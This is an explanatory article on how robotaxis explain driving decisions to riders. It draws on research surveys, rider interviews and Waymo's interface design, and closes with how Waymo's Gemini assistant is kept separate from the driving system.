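# Explaining a self-driving car's decisions to its riders

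## What does it mean to explain a driving decision to a rider?

A self-driving car's driving system is the hardware and software that perceive the road, choose a path and steer the car. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying riders within a set area without a human driver. Explaining the car's decisions to its riders means giving them messages, in speech, text or pictures, about what the car is doing or why. This has become a practical question as robotaxi services have grown. Waymo was deploying driverless cars to 15 US cities by August 2026, and the cars kept running into situations for which they had no set response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) reports that Apollo Go, a service in China, had provided 17 million rides by November 2025.

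Suppose a robotaxi slows to a stop halfway along a block, with no traffic light, no queue and, as far as the rider can see, nobody crossing. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) lists sudden stops among the troubles some riders have had, along with wrong turns and crashes. In an ordinary taxi, the rider would ask the driver what was happening. Here the rider may want to know whether the trip has paused or ended, what caused the stop, whether the sensors have detected the cyclist coming up on the right, what the car will do next, and whether something has broken.

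Riders' questions about a driving decision need different kinds of answer. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a research survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), separates "what are you doing?", which calls only for a description, from questions about causes. A rider can ask why the car stopped, why it did not steer round the parked van, or what it would do if the van moved off. Most of the work in the survey dealt with the plain "why", and answers to "why not" and "what if" were rare. A message that answers one question can leave the others open. For example, "stopping" on a screen is accurate but of little use to a rider wondering whether to get out.

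### How a driving system arrives at a stop

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual division of the work of driving into perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception software uses readings from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to identify the road surface and the objects on it. Localisation establishes where the car is, mostly by satellite positioning. Planning includes choosing a route across town, but the part relevant to a sudden stop is choosing the path and speed for the next few seconds, given the other vehicles and people nearby. Control carries out the plan by working the brakes, motor and steering.

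In the mid-block stop, the perception software might label a shape between two parked cars as a pedestrian and estimate its position and speed. The planner compares possible paths, rejects those that pass too close to where a pedestrian could be two seconds later, and chooses one that ends in a halt. The control software then applies the brakes. But the car could also have stopped for other reasons, and a rider in the back seat could not tell which one applied. The perception software could have mistaken a bin bag for a pedestrian. A localisation error could have put the car half a metre to one side of its true position, so that a parked car appeared to block the lane. Or the engineers may have tuned the planner to be very cautious on streets like this one.

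In a system with separate stages, engineers can at least inspect the results that each stage passes to the next. They can look up the label "pedestrian" in the log and see that the planner received it. Systems trained end to end offer less to inspect. In the purest form, a single neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, turns camera images into driving commands. Omeiza and colleagues describe a network by Kim and co-workers that went straight from images to acceleration and change of course. Nothing inside such a network has to correspond to a pedestrian. Engineers can train it to produce object labels as well, but the labels may not have affected the command.

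The planner is where the difficulty for explanations is greatest. If programmers wrote it as a list of rules, one of which is to brake for a pedestrian near the path, then the rule that applied is the reason for the stop, and the car can display it. A learned planner contains no such line, whether it sits inside a staged system or forms part of an end-to-end network. In outline it computes

y = f(x, θ)

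where x is the information about the scene, θ is the set of numbers fixed in training, and y is the path the car will follow. One run of the calculation yields y. It does not yield a statement of which part of x mattered, since all of x goes into the arithmetic together. Anyone who claims that the pedestrian caused the stop is making a claim about a second case, in which the pedestrian is missing from x, everything else is the same, and the car drives on. Checking that takes another calculation, which the planner has no need to do in order to drive. Even then the answer can mislead. With a pedestrian and a stalled lorry both in the way, taking out either one still leaves the car standing, and the test would clear them both.

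Someone has to build the explanation in addition to the driving system. Atakishiyev and colleagues write that people generally cannot understand how current self-driving cars reach their decisions. They also note that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is now the dominant method behind these cars.

### Kinds of explanation

Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as information that gives, in a form people can understand, a reason or part of a reason for something that happened. The field usually uses the term more broadly, to include messages that only name the action. These are what-explanations ("braking"), while why-explanations give the reason ("pedestrian ahead"). Only why-explanations meet the stricter definition, but a rider who has felt a jolt may well want a what-explanation. What-explanations are also much easier to get right, because the control software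 records the braking exactly, whereas a learned planner does not record the reason for it.

A why-explanation is faithful if it states what actually caused the decision, and merely plausible if it states something that could have caused it. Suppose the robotaxi stopped because its perception software mistook a bin bag for a pedestrian. "Stopping for a possible pedestrian" is faithful, although there is no pedestrian in the street. "Stopping for traffic" might satisfy the rider just as well, but it would misstate the reason for the stop even if there were traffic. Faithfulness matters because riders can check a message against what they see through the window but not against the planner.

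Many explanations are also post-hoc, meaning that a separate process produces them by interpreting a decision the planner has already made. The system by Kim and co-workers used one network to drive and a second to turn the video into sentences. It was trained on driving footage to which people had added explanations. A post-hoc explanation can be faithful if the second process identifies the real cause of the decision, but the design doesn't guarantee this. A network trained on human commentary may simply produce what a person would say about such a scene. Omeiza and colleagues raise a related doubt about the driving datasets that researchers use for this purpose, most of which contain video of the street but no record of the car's internal state.

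Riders, engineers, regulators and investigators want different things from an explanation. Engineers looking for a fault want technical detail and have the training to read it. Regulators and auditors want to know whether the system as a whole follows the rules, so a single stop interests them mainly as one of thousands. To illustrate what investigators need, Omeiza and colleagues use a case from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, with no witnesses. An investigator would need to know what the sensors registered and which road rules and signs the system acted on, and would have weeks to study the answer. A rider has a few seconds and no training, and is perhaps in the middle of something else, such as a phone call. An explanation for riders therefore has to leave out detail,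 even though the omitted detail may include the real cause.

### The rider and the supervising driver

People who drive a partly automated car, or must be ready to take over from it, are another audience, easily confused with riders because they sit in the same car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference on the subject, defines six levels by how human and machine share the work. At Levels 0 to 2 a human is driving, even when a Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, because the human must watch the road and step in when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, while someone stays ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also copes with its own failures, within a limited area or range of conditions, and a Level 5 system does so wherever a human could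 drive. Deng and He place the leading robotaxis at Level 4.

A rider is what SAE International calls a passenger, a user with no role in operating the vehicle. While a Level 4 or 5 system is engaged, everyone in the car is a passenger, whichever seat they are in. Someone behind the wheel on a motorway is a passenger while a Level 4 motorway feature is running and becomes a driver again at the exit. A safety driver, the trained employee who takes over a test car when needed, is not a rider.

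The standard also helps explain the mid-block stop. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as being parked at the roadside, if an important part fails, a user requests it, or the car is about to leave the area or conditions it was designed for. So a stop may be part of ordinary driving and last five seconds, or it may end the trip. In either case, the rider doesn't have to do anything. A rider may ask the system to disengage, but the system may delay doing so.

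Much of the research on trust in automated cars has tested people at the wheel. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster et al., 2023), a review by researchers from universities and BMW, uses as its worked example an on-road study of 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) examines trust in highly automated driving and how takeovers affect it. Such work is useful, but explanations serve a different purpose for drivers than for riders. A message helps a supervising driver decide whether to take the wheel, and a good one may get the driver's hands there half a second sooner. A robotaxi rider doesn't make that decision, so measures like takeover time don't apply.

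Other differences between drivers and riders probably change the results too. Drivers can take back control, and Walker and colleagues argue that believing one could do so is part of how people calibrate their trust. Drivers are also supposed to be watching the road, so they can compare a message with what is happening outside, while a rider who was reading when the car braked can't. If drivers misread a certain icon, it seems reasonable to expect that riders will too. A finding that a certain message made drivers more relaxed is a much less reliable guide to how riders would react, because those drivers could brake the car themselves.

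Deng and He point out that most studies of robotaxi riders used virtual reality or a hidden human driver who pretended to be the machine, and that a human cannot reproduce the way a robotaxi drives. Their own study, based on interviews with 18 users in China, is one of the exceptions.

### Feeling safe, and trusting the right amount

An explanation can change how riders feel and what they understand. One such feeling is perceived safety, which is how safe a rider feels, as opposed to the measured risk of a crash. Riders' understanding includes their mental model, the idea of how the car works that they use to predict what it will do. An explanation can change either one without changing the other. For example, a calm voice saying that all is well may raise perceived safety without correcting the rider's mental model or changing the crash risk.

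Trust is distinct from perceived safety and comfort, and Walker and colleagues warn against measuring either of those in its place. Most researchers use the definition in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but other factors also affect reliance. A rider may distrust robotaxis and still take one at two in the morning because no other transport is available, so a company's ride count is poor evidence of how much its riders trust its cars.

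More trust is not always better. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call it overtrust when it exceeds that and distrust when it falls short. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. For distrust, they cite some paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

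Calibration on average is not enough either. Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates good performance from bad. If trust and capability were both scored from 0 to 100, a car might score 95 on dry, quiet streets and 55 in heavy rain, while a rider's trust stayed around 75 in both. That trust would be right on average, but about 20 points too low on dry streets and 20 points too high in rain. Trust can also be more or less specific. It may apply to the whole car or to one function, such as handling roadworks, and it may follow changes in capability from moment to moment or only over months. A message about a particular stop could make trust more specific, but experiments are needed to test whether it does. The effect is hard to measure, partly because trust and capability are not really on the same scale.

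According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). A rider sees performance by riding. A faithful explanation of why the car did something adds information about process. This could affect how well trust survives a bad moment, because Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several foundations and fragile when it has only one.

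Walker and colleagues consider overtrust a smaller worry for riders than the risk that people will refuse a service that would have benefited them. A Level 2 driver who trusts too much may fail to brake, whereas a Level 4 passenger is not required to take control. But riders still decide whether to get in on a foggy night, ask for a stop, or call for help when the car has been stopped in a traffic lane for three minutes, and too much trust can lead them to decide badly. Walker and colleagues themselves hold that calibrated trust is the right aim at every level of automation, and they criticise researchers who try to maximise trust.

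Trust also differs between people and changes over time. Hoff and Bashir's model, which is widely used in this field, divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, before any contact with a particular machine. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the weather, the traffic or how confident the person feels at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, gained at first from news reports, manuals and friends, and later from use. Walker and colleagues find the line between situational and learned trust too blurred, since people learn from situations. They prefer to separate the expectations people bring with them from the adjustments they make once they have used the system.

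The 15 drivers in the cruise-control study read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road dropped out of their mental models. If riders learn the same way, someone whose car first stops in the middle of a block after twenty smooth trips will have high trust in it but only a faint idea of what it cannot do.

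## What worries people about riding in a car they do not understand?

Few people have ridden in a self-driving car, and most say they would be uneasy doing so. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed Americans about self-driving cars every year since 2016. In January 2025, 61% of the drivers surveyed were afraid of the cars, 13% trusted them and 26% were unsure, InsideEVs reported. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, an article from one of AAA's regional clubs, reports that 888 of the 1,095 adults interviewed qualified for the sample. Of these drivers, 74% had heard of robotaxis and 53% said they would not choose to ride in one. Trust in self-driving cars had risen from 9% the year before, but the survey's overall margin of error was 4.4 percentage points, so part of the rise may be noise.

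AAA's research charity runs a separate survey each summer, and its longer record shows comfort falling. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) combines seven years of answers, 1,992 of them from 2025. Respondents first watched a video about the levels of automation, and the researchers then kept only licensed drivers who claimed at least some understanding of them. One question was "How comfortable would you be using the modes of transportation with level 5?", and respondents could answer "comfortable", "somewhat comfortable" or "not comfortable at all". Over the period, the share who were at least somewhat comfortable fell for taxis and ride-hailing cars, buses and private cars, and rose only for trains and subways. The answers may not fully apply to the robotaxis now in service, which are Level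 4.

In the same survey, drivers rated each worry on a five-point scale. In 2025, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car's technology "might malfunction", 71.7% about price, 68.1% about hacking and 61.4% about data privacy. For Level 2 cars, which a human still drives, the figure for malfunction was 47.2%. Respondents may have understood "malfunction" differently. One may have pictured a crash and another an hour stuck at a junction, and an explanation would help the second much more than the first. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that news coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes has shaped these opinions.

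YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, more so than Americans, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that British people fear job losses most. Messages inside the car cannot address that fear.

### People who have ridden and people who have not

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Its report, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), found that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. Four in ten of those who had already ridden in one said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

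Batur and Pendyala report similar results in *America meets the self-driving car*, based on a larger survey from the same months. Of the 8,567 US adults surveyed, about 7% had ridden in a self-driving car. 24.7% said they would be somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in one, close to the combined 23% for Pew's top answers. The figure was nearly 72% among people who had ridden in one before and 21% among the rest. Fewer people, 16.1%, were comfortable sharing the ride with strangers, a concern that has little to do with how the car drives.

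People who already feel comfortable with robotaxis are more likely to try one, so the link between riding and comfort doesn't prove that riding reduces fear. Batur and Pendyala's figures imply that about 20% of the people who would be comfortable riding alone have ridden, against less than 3% of everyone else. If a ride had no effect on comfort, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to have taken one. That difference is large but not implausible, since ridership also varied widely between other groups in the same survey. Of adults aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as those with some college education. Probably riding makes people more comfortable, and comfortable people are also more likely to ride. Separating the two effects would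 require questioning the same people before and after their first ride.

Living near a driverless ride-hailing service does not seem to be enough to make people trust it. Waymo operates in Los Angeles, but the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026 and found that only 5% had recently used such a service. Most remained sceptical of its safety, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

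Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this about as much as people who had not. Robotaxi riders cannot take control, and whether information can substitute for that control is a separate question.

### What robotaxi users in China described

Surveys like these measure how many people are uneasy but provide little information about which moments of a trip make them so. Deng and He recruited people who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months, mostly through the Chinese social media platforms Rednote and WeChat. They interviewed them by voice call in October and November 2025, for an average of 56 minutes each. The eight women and ten men were between 19 and 29 years old, and most had a university degree. Two had taken a single ride and one had taken more than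 a hundred. Sixteen had used Apollo Go, so the researchers also took 22 rides, in three cities and with three companies, to see whether other services differed. They rode by day and by night, in clear weather and in rain, and kept diaries of what happened, how it felt and which of the car's actions confused them. They then sorted the interviews and diaries into themes.

The interviewees disagreed about safety. Some doubted that software could match a human driver's reflexes in an emergency. One woman expected to feel helpless if something went wrong, because she could not step in. A man wondered whether the car's programmers even had driving licences. Others felt safer than in an ordinary taxi, since a robotaxi doesn't speed, get tired or look at its phone. A 25-year-old woman mentioned late-night arguments she had had with taxi drivers.

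The incidents they described are more useful for thinking about explanations. A 20-year-old man's robotaxi switched on its hazard lights and stopped in the middle of the road when something like a bag, perhaps puffed up by the wind, lay in front of it. On another trip, his car met a second robotaxi at a turn, and both waited for ten or twenty minutes while the screen kept showing that there was a car ahead. Another man, who expected robotaxis to be timid, was shocked when his cut into a lane, and thought something had gone wrong with it. A woman on her second ride saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard. She did not know what it meant, and said a more nervous person might have found it quite scary.

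The first author had the most frightening ride. The car went abnormally slowly, and she panicked and wanted to get out, but saw no emergency button. She eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and an employee took over remotely and stopped the car. Nobody ever explained to her what had happened.

Deng and He conclude that people build their sense of safety during the ride by continually interpreting what the car does. A counterintuitive decision, "however reasonable from the system's perspective", could therefore add to a rider's uncertainty, distrust and anxiety. This is their interpretation of interviews and diaries; they did not measure anxiety, compare odd manoeuvres with ordinary ones, or test the same manoeuvre with and without an explanation. The incidents fit the idea. Stopping for an unidentified object is defensible, but it left a rider in the middle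 of the road with hazard lights flashing. The slow drive, however, may have been a real fault, and the passenger had no way to tell whether it was.

The interviewees wanted the car to tell them more. One said that if it stopped suddenly because of an accident ahead, it should say so and offer another route. A 19-year-old woman found it a little scary to be alone in a closed space, and wanted to know what was happening ahead and how many minutes she would have to wait. The explanations they had heard so far gave little detail. A woman who had taken 67 rides said the car sometimes announced that traffic was "a bit complex", and seemed to use the same sentence every time. Most interviewees wanted reasons for unusual events such as hard braking or a long stop, although one also wanted to hear about ordinary lane changes.

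### The questions people ask when the car can answer

Deng and He's interviewees were recalling rides that were sometimes months old. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) at the University of Michigan collected questions in a laboratory, immediately after participants had watched a drive on video. In autumn 2022, 17 people each watched six 30-second videos filmed through the windscreen of a moving car. Nine were 51 or older, and all had a driving licence. The researchers told them the car was fully autonomous and they were passengers who could not take over. Two videos showed uneventful driving, two a near-crash and two a crash. After each video, participants took a short quiz on what they had seen and could then type questions to the car for as long as they liked. A researcher posing as the car typed replies based on expert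 notes on the video, and wrote "I don't know" when the notes held no answer.

The 17 participants asked more than 300 questions, or about three for each video. Many were about the car's state or what it was doing. After incidents, participants also disputed the car's decisions and looked for answers that might repair their trust in it. They also asked what self-driving cars can do and how they work in general. Existing explanation methods do not easily cover this range of questions because their designers had engineers in mind. For example, showing which parts of a camera image influenced the braking does not explain who was at fault in a crash.

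The videos came from a study of ordinary motorists, so a human was driving in all of them. In one crash described in that dataset, the driver was rummaging in the glove compartment just before a turn and ran over the kerb. A participant who believed that software was driving would want to know how it could fail to detect the kerb, but any true answer would have to be about the human driver. The high share of crashes probably affected the questions as well, because passengers who crash on two trips out of six are likely to ask a lot about blame. The list is a good guide to what people want to know after something has gone wrong, but a weaker guide to what they wonder about on an ordinary trip.

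A second study, with 83 participants, tested whether answering people's questions helped them understand the car's decisions. Participants again watched videos of real driving that the researchers presented as recordings from a self-driving car. In one condition, they received no explanation. In another, they read a fixed text that described and justified the car's decisions. In a third, they could ask questions and get answers but had no text, and in a fourth, they had both the text and the answers. On a test of understanding that Molaei and colleagues developed themselves, participants who had both scored higher than those who had no explanation and those who could only ask questions.

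Questions alone may have done less well because people who have just watched a confusing event don't know what to ask until they have read an account of it. The summary of the results includes no advantage for combining questions with the fixed text over using the text alone, so the study is weak evidence that a car needs to hold conversations. The study also tested understanding, and someone who understands why the car nearly hit a pedestrian may be less willing to get in next time.

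Researchers who show people a video and then ask about it are assuming that the passenger can see. Blind and low-vision passengers could benefit greatly from driverless cars, but many of the questions above would be different for them. When the car stops at a red light, a blind rider may need a message to explain the stop, while a sighted rider can just see the light. Blind riders are also less able to check what the car tells them against the scene outside, so wrong messages are harder for them to catch. Deng and He propose that an arriving robotaxi should make a sound or make the rider's phone vibrate, so that blind and low-vision passengers know it is there. During the trip, they suggest letting riders choose between spoken and visual explanations.

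### Which worries can an explanation answer?

An explanation can settle a worry that comes from a lack of information, if the car has that information. This is clearest when the car stops unexpectedly. If it has stopped for an object in the road, a short message saying so lets the rider know that the car is working and the trip will go on. Explanations can help in the same way with hard braking, sudden lane changes and detours to make a legal U-turn. One of Deng and He's interviewees complained about such a detour. He reckoned that the car drove perhaps another kilometre where a taxi driver would have turned round. If he had known the rule, he would at least have known that the car wasn't lost.

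Riders may also doubt whether the car has noticed a cyclist, and the car can address this without explaining its decisions. Showing the cyclist in the right place on a screen indicates that the perception software has registered something there. The woman with 67 rides mentioned a similar sign, a red roadworks icon on the car's map. But an icon may come from stored map data rather than the sensors, and a car that has detected a cyclist may still pass too close.

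Being stranded is a different worry because the rider needs more than information. In the stand-off between the two robotaxis, the message on the screen was true, but the rider was still confused about why his car had stopped. He could have used an estimate of the wait, a statement of whether the trip was over, and some sign that a person knew about the problem. The car may not know how long the wait will be, though, and even a perfect explanation would not have moved either vehicle. Somebody has to reroute one of them remotely or come out and drive it away. A rider who wants to leave also needs to know how to open the door. Deng and He found a safety video that told passengers to press an emergency release button, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. Clear instructions would remove some of the fear of being trapped, though they would not explain the car's decisions.

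A company can also only partly answer riders' worries about fog, heavy rain or darkness. It can tell them which conditions its cars can operate in and when it will suspend the service, which helps them plan but does not make the sensors work better. This information may not even reassure them. One interviewee took the suspension of service in extreme weather as a sign that the company was staying in its comfort zone, though it could equally be a sign of good judgement.

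A truthful explanation of a real fault may help the rider decide what to do, but it does not remove the danger. If the brakes are failing or the software has lost track of a lorry, the rider is right to be afraid, and the car needs to be stopped safely and repaired. Nor does an explanation protect against hacking, which worried more than two thirds of the drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey. People outside the car can also be a threat. Suppose two men step in front of a robotaxi at night to keep it from moving, and start banging on the windows. "Stopped for pedestrians" would accurately explain why the car stopped, but the passenger would already know that. She would need locked doors, a quick way to reach a human being, and perhaps a car that can reverse.

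Some worries are about blame or privacy rather than driving decisions. The young man from the stand-off was afraid that if his robotaxi hit someone, he might be blamed because he had ordered it. Lawmakers can settle that question in a way a dashboard cannot. Several interviewees asked who could watch the camera footage from inside the car and under what conditions. The operator could answer that in plain language before the trip starts.

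Malfunction was the most common fear in the AAA Foundation's survey, at 80.6%. An explanation may be all a rider needs when the car only looks broken, as with the bag in the road, but it is not enough when something is wrong. The survey question did not separate these two cases, so nobody knows how much of the 80.6% each accounts for.

### Many riders relax without an explanation

Plenty of riders, though, are not alarmed during their trips. The man with more than a hundred rides told Deng and He that at first he worried about the car running out of power or losing its signal. Neither happened, and he gradually felt more at ease. A woman who had ridden only once already felt freer to speak her mind than in a car with a human driver. Another regular user seemed comfortable enough in the car to wish he could pay to stay in it for half an hour while it was parked and lie down.

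The sample is biased towards this result, since people who hated their first ride are unlikely to keep riding. Not everyone relaxes completely, either. A woman who had taken 20 to 30 rides said she still paid more attention to the road in a robotaxi than she would with a human driver. But the trend agrees with the American surveys, and it suggests that some of the unease is a fear of the unfamiliar, which a few uneventful rides will relieve more easily than any message. If so, explanations matter most on early rides and when something unusual happens.

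But repeated rides do not correct every mistaken idea. One interviewee who had taken four or five rides was sure that the cabin camera was only for calls and recorded nothing, which the researchers identified as a misunderstanding. The man who had sat through the stand-off kept using robotaxis and had taken eight or nine rides by November 2025. He said he would not take one when there were a lot of pedestrians, or in heavy traffic, where it might get stuck. He had a more specific idea of the car's weaknesses than most of the others, and he may well have got it from the ten or twenty minutes he spent stuck behind another robotaxi.

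## What do robotaxis tell their riders today?

Since 2017, Waymo has shown its riders short messages about what the car is doing, and its designers have explained how they chose them. In October of that year, the company opened its Californian test site to the press. Korosec (2017), in *Here's the First Look Inside Waymo's Self-Driving Minivans*, described two screens on the backs of the headrests. Once the rider pressed "start ride", they showed the arrival time at the top and a live view of the route with pedestrians, other vehicles and objects in the road. Messages near the bottom usually explained the minivan's behaviour. If it stopped at a junction because someone was about to cross, the message read "yielding to pedestrians" and the crosswalk lit up on the screen.

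Waymo described the same design in a 2019 blog post, *Driven by Waymo, Designed with Trust*, when its commercial service had just over a thousand riders. The screen always shows a simplified view of what the sensors detect. A "status layer" on top of this view can display a message suited to the situation. In the company's example, a rider whose car has stopped for longer than usual looks up, reads "yielding to pedestrians", and finds the pedestrians on the screen.

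Those three words give both the action and the reason, and the rider can compare the drawing with the view through the window. They leave out how long the wait will be. The post also doesn't describe how the software selects a message, so an outsider can't tell whether "yielding to pedestrians" is the planner's actual reason for stopping or whether the software simply matches a stop with the nearest pedestrian.

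Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview with Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, from about the same time, adds to the list of what the status layer covers: traffic signals, stop signs, railway crossings, speed limits, school zones and trip progress. Waymo used sound sparingly. It might play a sound with a message when the car braked suddenly for something the rider could not see. A less relaxing sound meant the rider had to do something, such as close a door.

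One feature from 2017 imitated a human driver, who has to turn their head to check for traffic. Korosec reports that before a right turn, the view on the screen swung to the left to signal that the car was looking for oncoming traffic. Waymo's sensors cover every direction at once, as Powell pointed out, so the swing showed riders something that was not happening. It may well have calmed nervous passengers, and it pointed them to the traffic that mattered for the turn. But anyone who took it literally would have concluded that the car could not see what was coming from the right.

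### Why the designers left most of the data out

Ryan Powell's team at Waymo began by riding in ordinary cars and watching how passengers and drivers communicate. In the Institute of Design's recorded talk *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025), he describes a passenger who is looking at her phone when the car slows down. She glances up, sees the driver watching a jogger, and goes back to her phone without either of them speaking. The rider screen is supposed to replace that glance at the driver, so it has to make sense in about a second.

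Waymo's engineers use a different display, which shows everything the car can detect and what is affecting its behaviour. Powell considered it "way too complex" for people who only want to get from one place to another. He also did not want riders to watch the screen throughout the trip, since much of the appeal of a driverless car is being free to do something else. These are good reasons to show riders less, since a rider who wants to know whether to worry doesn't need the detail that an engineer needs after changing the code for passing cyclists.

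But the designers also chose what to show based on how it affected riders' trust. Early versions drew nearby cars from the points where the lidar's laser beams hit them. The beams only hit the sides facing the Waymo, so the cars looked half-drawn, and riders concluded that the Waymo could not see well. The engineers objected that it could see the length of three football fields when nothing blocked the view. The team tried filling in the missing parts, but the result still looked like a bug, so they settled on plain blue boxes. They kept the laser points for pedestrians and cyclists because, Powell told Google Design, riders liked seeing arms and legs move.

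Replacing a half-drawn car with a box need not mislead riders. The fragments were closer to the raw sensor readings, but the box is closer to the perception software's estimate, based on those readings, that a vehicle of roughly that size is in that place. The box corrected the impression that the software had detected only half of each car. It may also give riders a false impression of certainty, because the blue rectangle looks the same whether the software's confidence is high or low, and Powell does not mention any sign that marks the difference.

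Waymo's researchers found that riders became more anxious near roadworks, which can appear within a day, because they wondered whether the car understood what was going on. The perception software already recognised traffic cones, so the designers only had to show them on the display. Powell says this small change greatly increased trust and that riders in the company's studies still bring it up, but he gives no figures.

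A row of cones on the screen, like a cyclist, shows only that the perception software has detected something. It doesn't show whether the planner will choose the right way through, which is what a nervous rider would most like to know. The extra trust the cones create is deserved if Waymo's cars handle roadworks well, but misplaced if they handle them less well than other streets. Powell treats higher trust as the measure of success, a habit that Walker and colleagues criticise.

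Experienced riders can learn more from the display than it was designed to tell them. A YouTuber named Johnson, who documents his Waymo rides, told the Arizona television station ABC15 that he could sometimes tell the car had got into "a weird situation" because the hazard lights came on, the steering looked odd, or the line marking the planned path became very short. He also said it was not entirely clear in all cases when a human was intervening. Waymo told California's regulators in January 2026 that a car sometimes asks its Remote Assistance staff for information about a scene, and that they are supposed to respond within seconds. If the car stops while it waits for an answer, a drawing of the street can't show riders the reason. New riders probably can't guess it from a shortened line, as Johnson can.

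### The Ojai and its Calm Mode

Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, is an electric van that the company designed for ride-hailing. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced the first public rides in May, which were free and limited to selected riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles* (Garcia, 2026) reports that by late August the vans were running in Los Angeles alongside the older Jaguars.

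The van has three large screens, and Waymo redesigned what they show in July 2026. *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* calls this the first major update to the interface in years. What each screen shows now depends on which seats are occupied. Someone riding alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other two screens may show a simplified trip status or a media player. Ride information stays in view next to the music and cabin controls (9to5Google, 2026). Riders can also choose Calm Mode, which dims the screen and leaves "very minimal trip info".

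Most trips need no explanation most of the time, and many regular riders relax without one, so showing less information is not necessarily a loss. One man told Deng and He that he would pay to lie down in a parked robotaxi, and he would presumably like Calm Mode. But a rider who has dimmed the screen and closed her eyes is the most likely to be startled by a hard stop, and she has the least information to explain it. The obvious remedy is for the screen to brighten and show the reason whenever the car stops unexpectedly. Waymo's announcement does not cover what Calm Mode does when that happens.

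Riders can also turn on Assistive Audio, a setting in Waymo's app that adds spoken information during the ride. It is mainly for people with impaired vision. Waymo told the regulators that this information includes, for example, "why the car is yielding".

### An assistant that cannot see the road

The July update also added a voice assistant based on Gemini, Google's AI model. Electrek's *Waymo adds Google’s Gemini AI assistant and new UI to Ojai robotaxi* (2026) reports that it can hold a full spoken conversation without relying on a fixed list of commands. After pressing an icon, riders can ask it to set the air conditioning to 65 degrees, find a good coffee shop or give the history of a monument. It also handles "journey information" and general questions about Waymo.

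The Gemini assistant in Waymo's cars is not connected to the driving in a way that would help it explain a stop. Waymo compares Gemini to "a helpful passenger" and keeps it separate from the Waymo Driver, its driving system. A rider can ask Gemini to have the car pull over, but it otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route, and it "does not have access to real-time driving data". Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes the two systems as entirely independent.

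This is an odd result for a company whose designers set out to replace the conversation between passenger and driver. Riders in the Ojai can now talk to an assistant, and if the van stops in the middle of a block, they will naturally ask it why. But the assistant has no view of the road and no information about why the van stopped. The driving system, which made the decision, communicates through status messages.

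### The instructions in the app's code

Seven months before the launch, a researcher found out how Waymo planned to handle such questions. Gülen (2025), in *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant*, reported in December 2025 that Jane Manchun Wong had discovered the assistant's system prompt in the code of Waymo's mobile app. A system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives a language model before a conversation starts, which govern how it behaves. This one is more than 1,200 lines long and includes six approved jokes. Wong reproduces large parts of it in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*.

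The instructions require the assistant to keep itself distinct from the driving system. If a rider asks how it sees the road, it must answer that the Waymo Driver uses lidar, cameras and radar, and must never describe the sensors as its own. When riders comment on the driving, complain about it or question it, the assistant must never "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" what the car is doing in real time or any particular driving event. This rule also covers accidents, videos and news reports. Without sounding defensive or apologetic, the assistant must politely say that it cannot analyse specific events, then immediately make a general statement that the system puts safety first. If riders complain about their own trip, it also points them to the feedback form in the app.

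The assistant has a separate procedure for nervous riders, who might say "Is this safe?" or "That seems close". It should acknowledge the feeling and then make a brief, confident statement about safety. The sample answer assures the rider that the driving system can detect objects in every direction and is designed to keep well clear of them.

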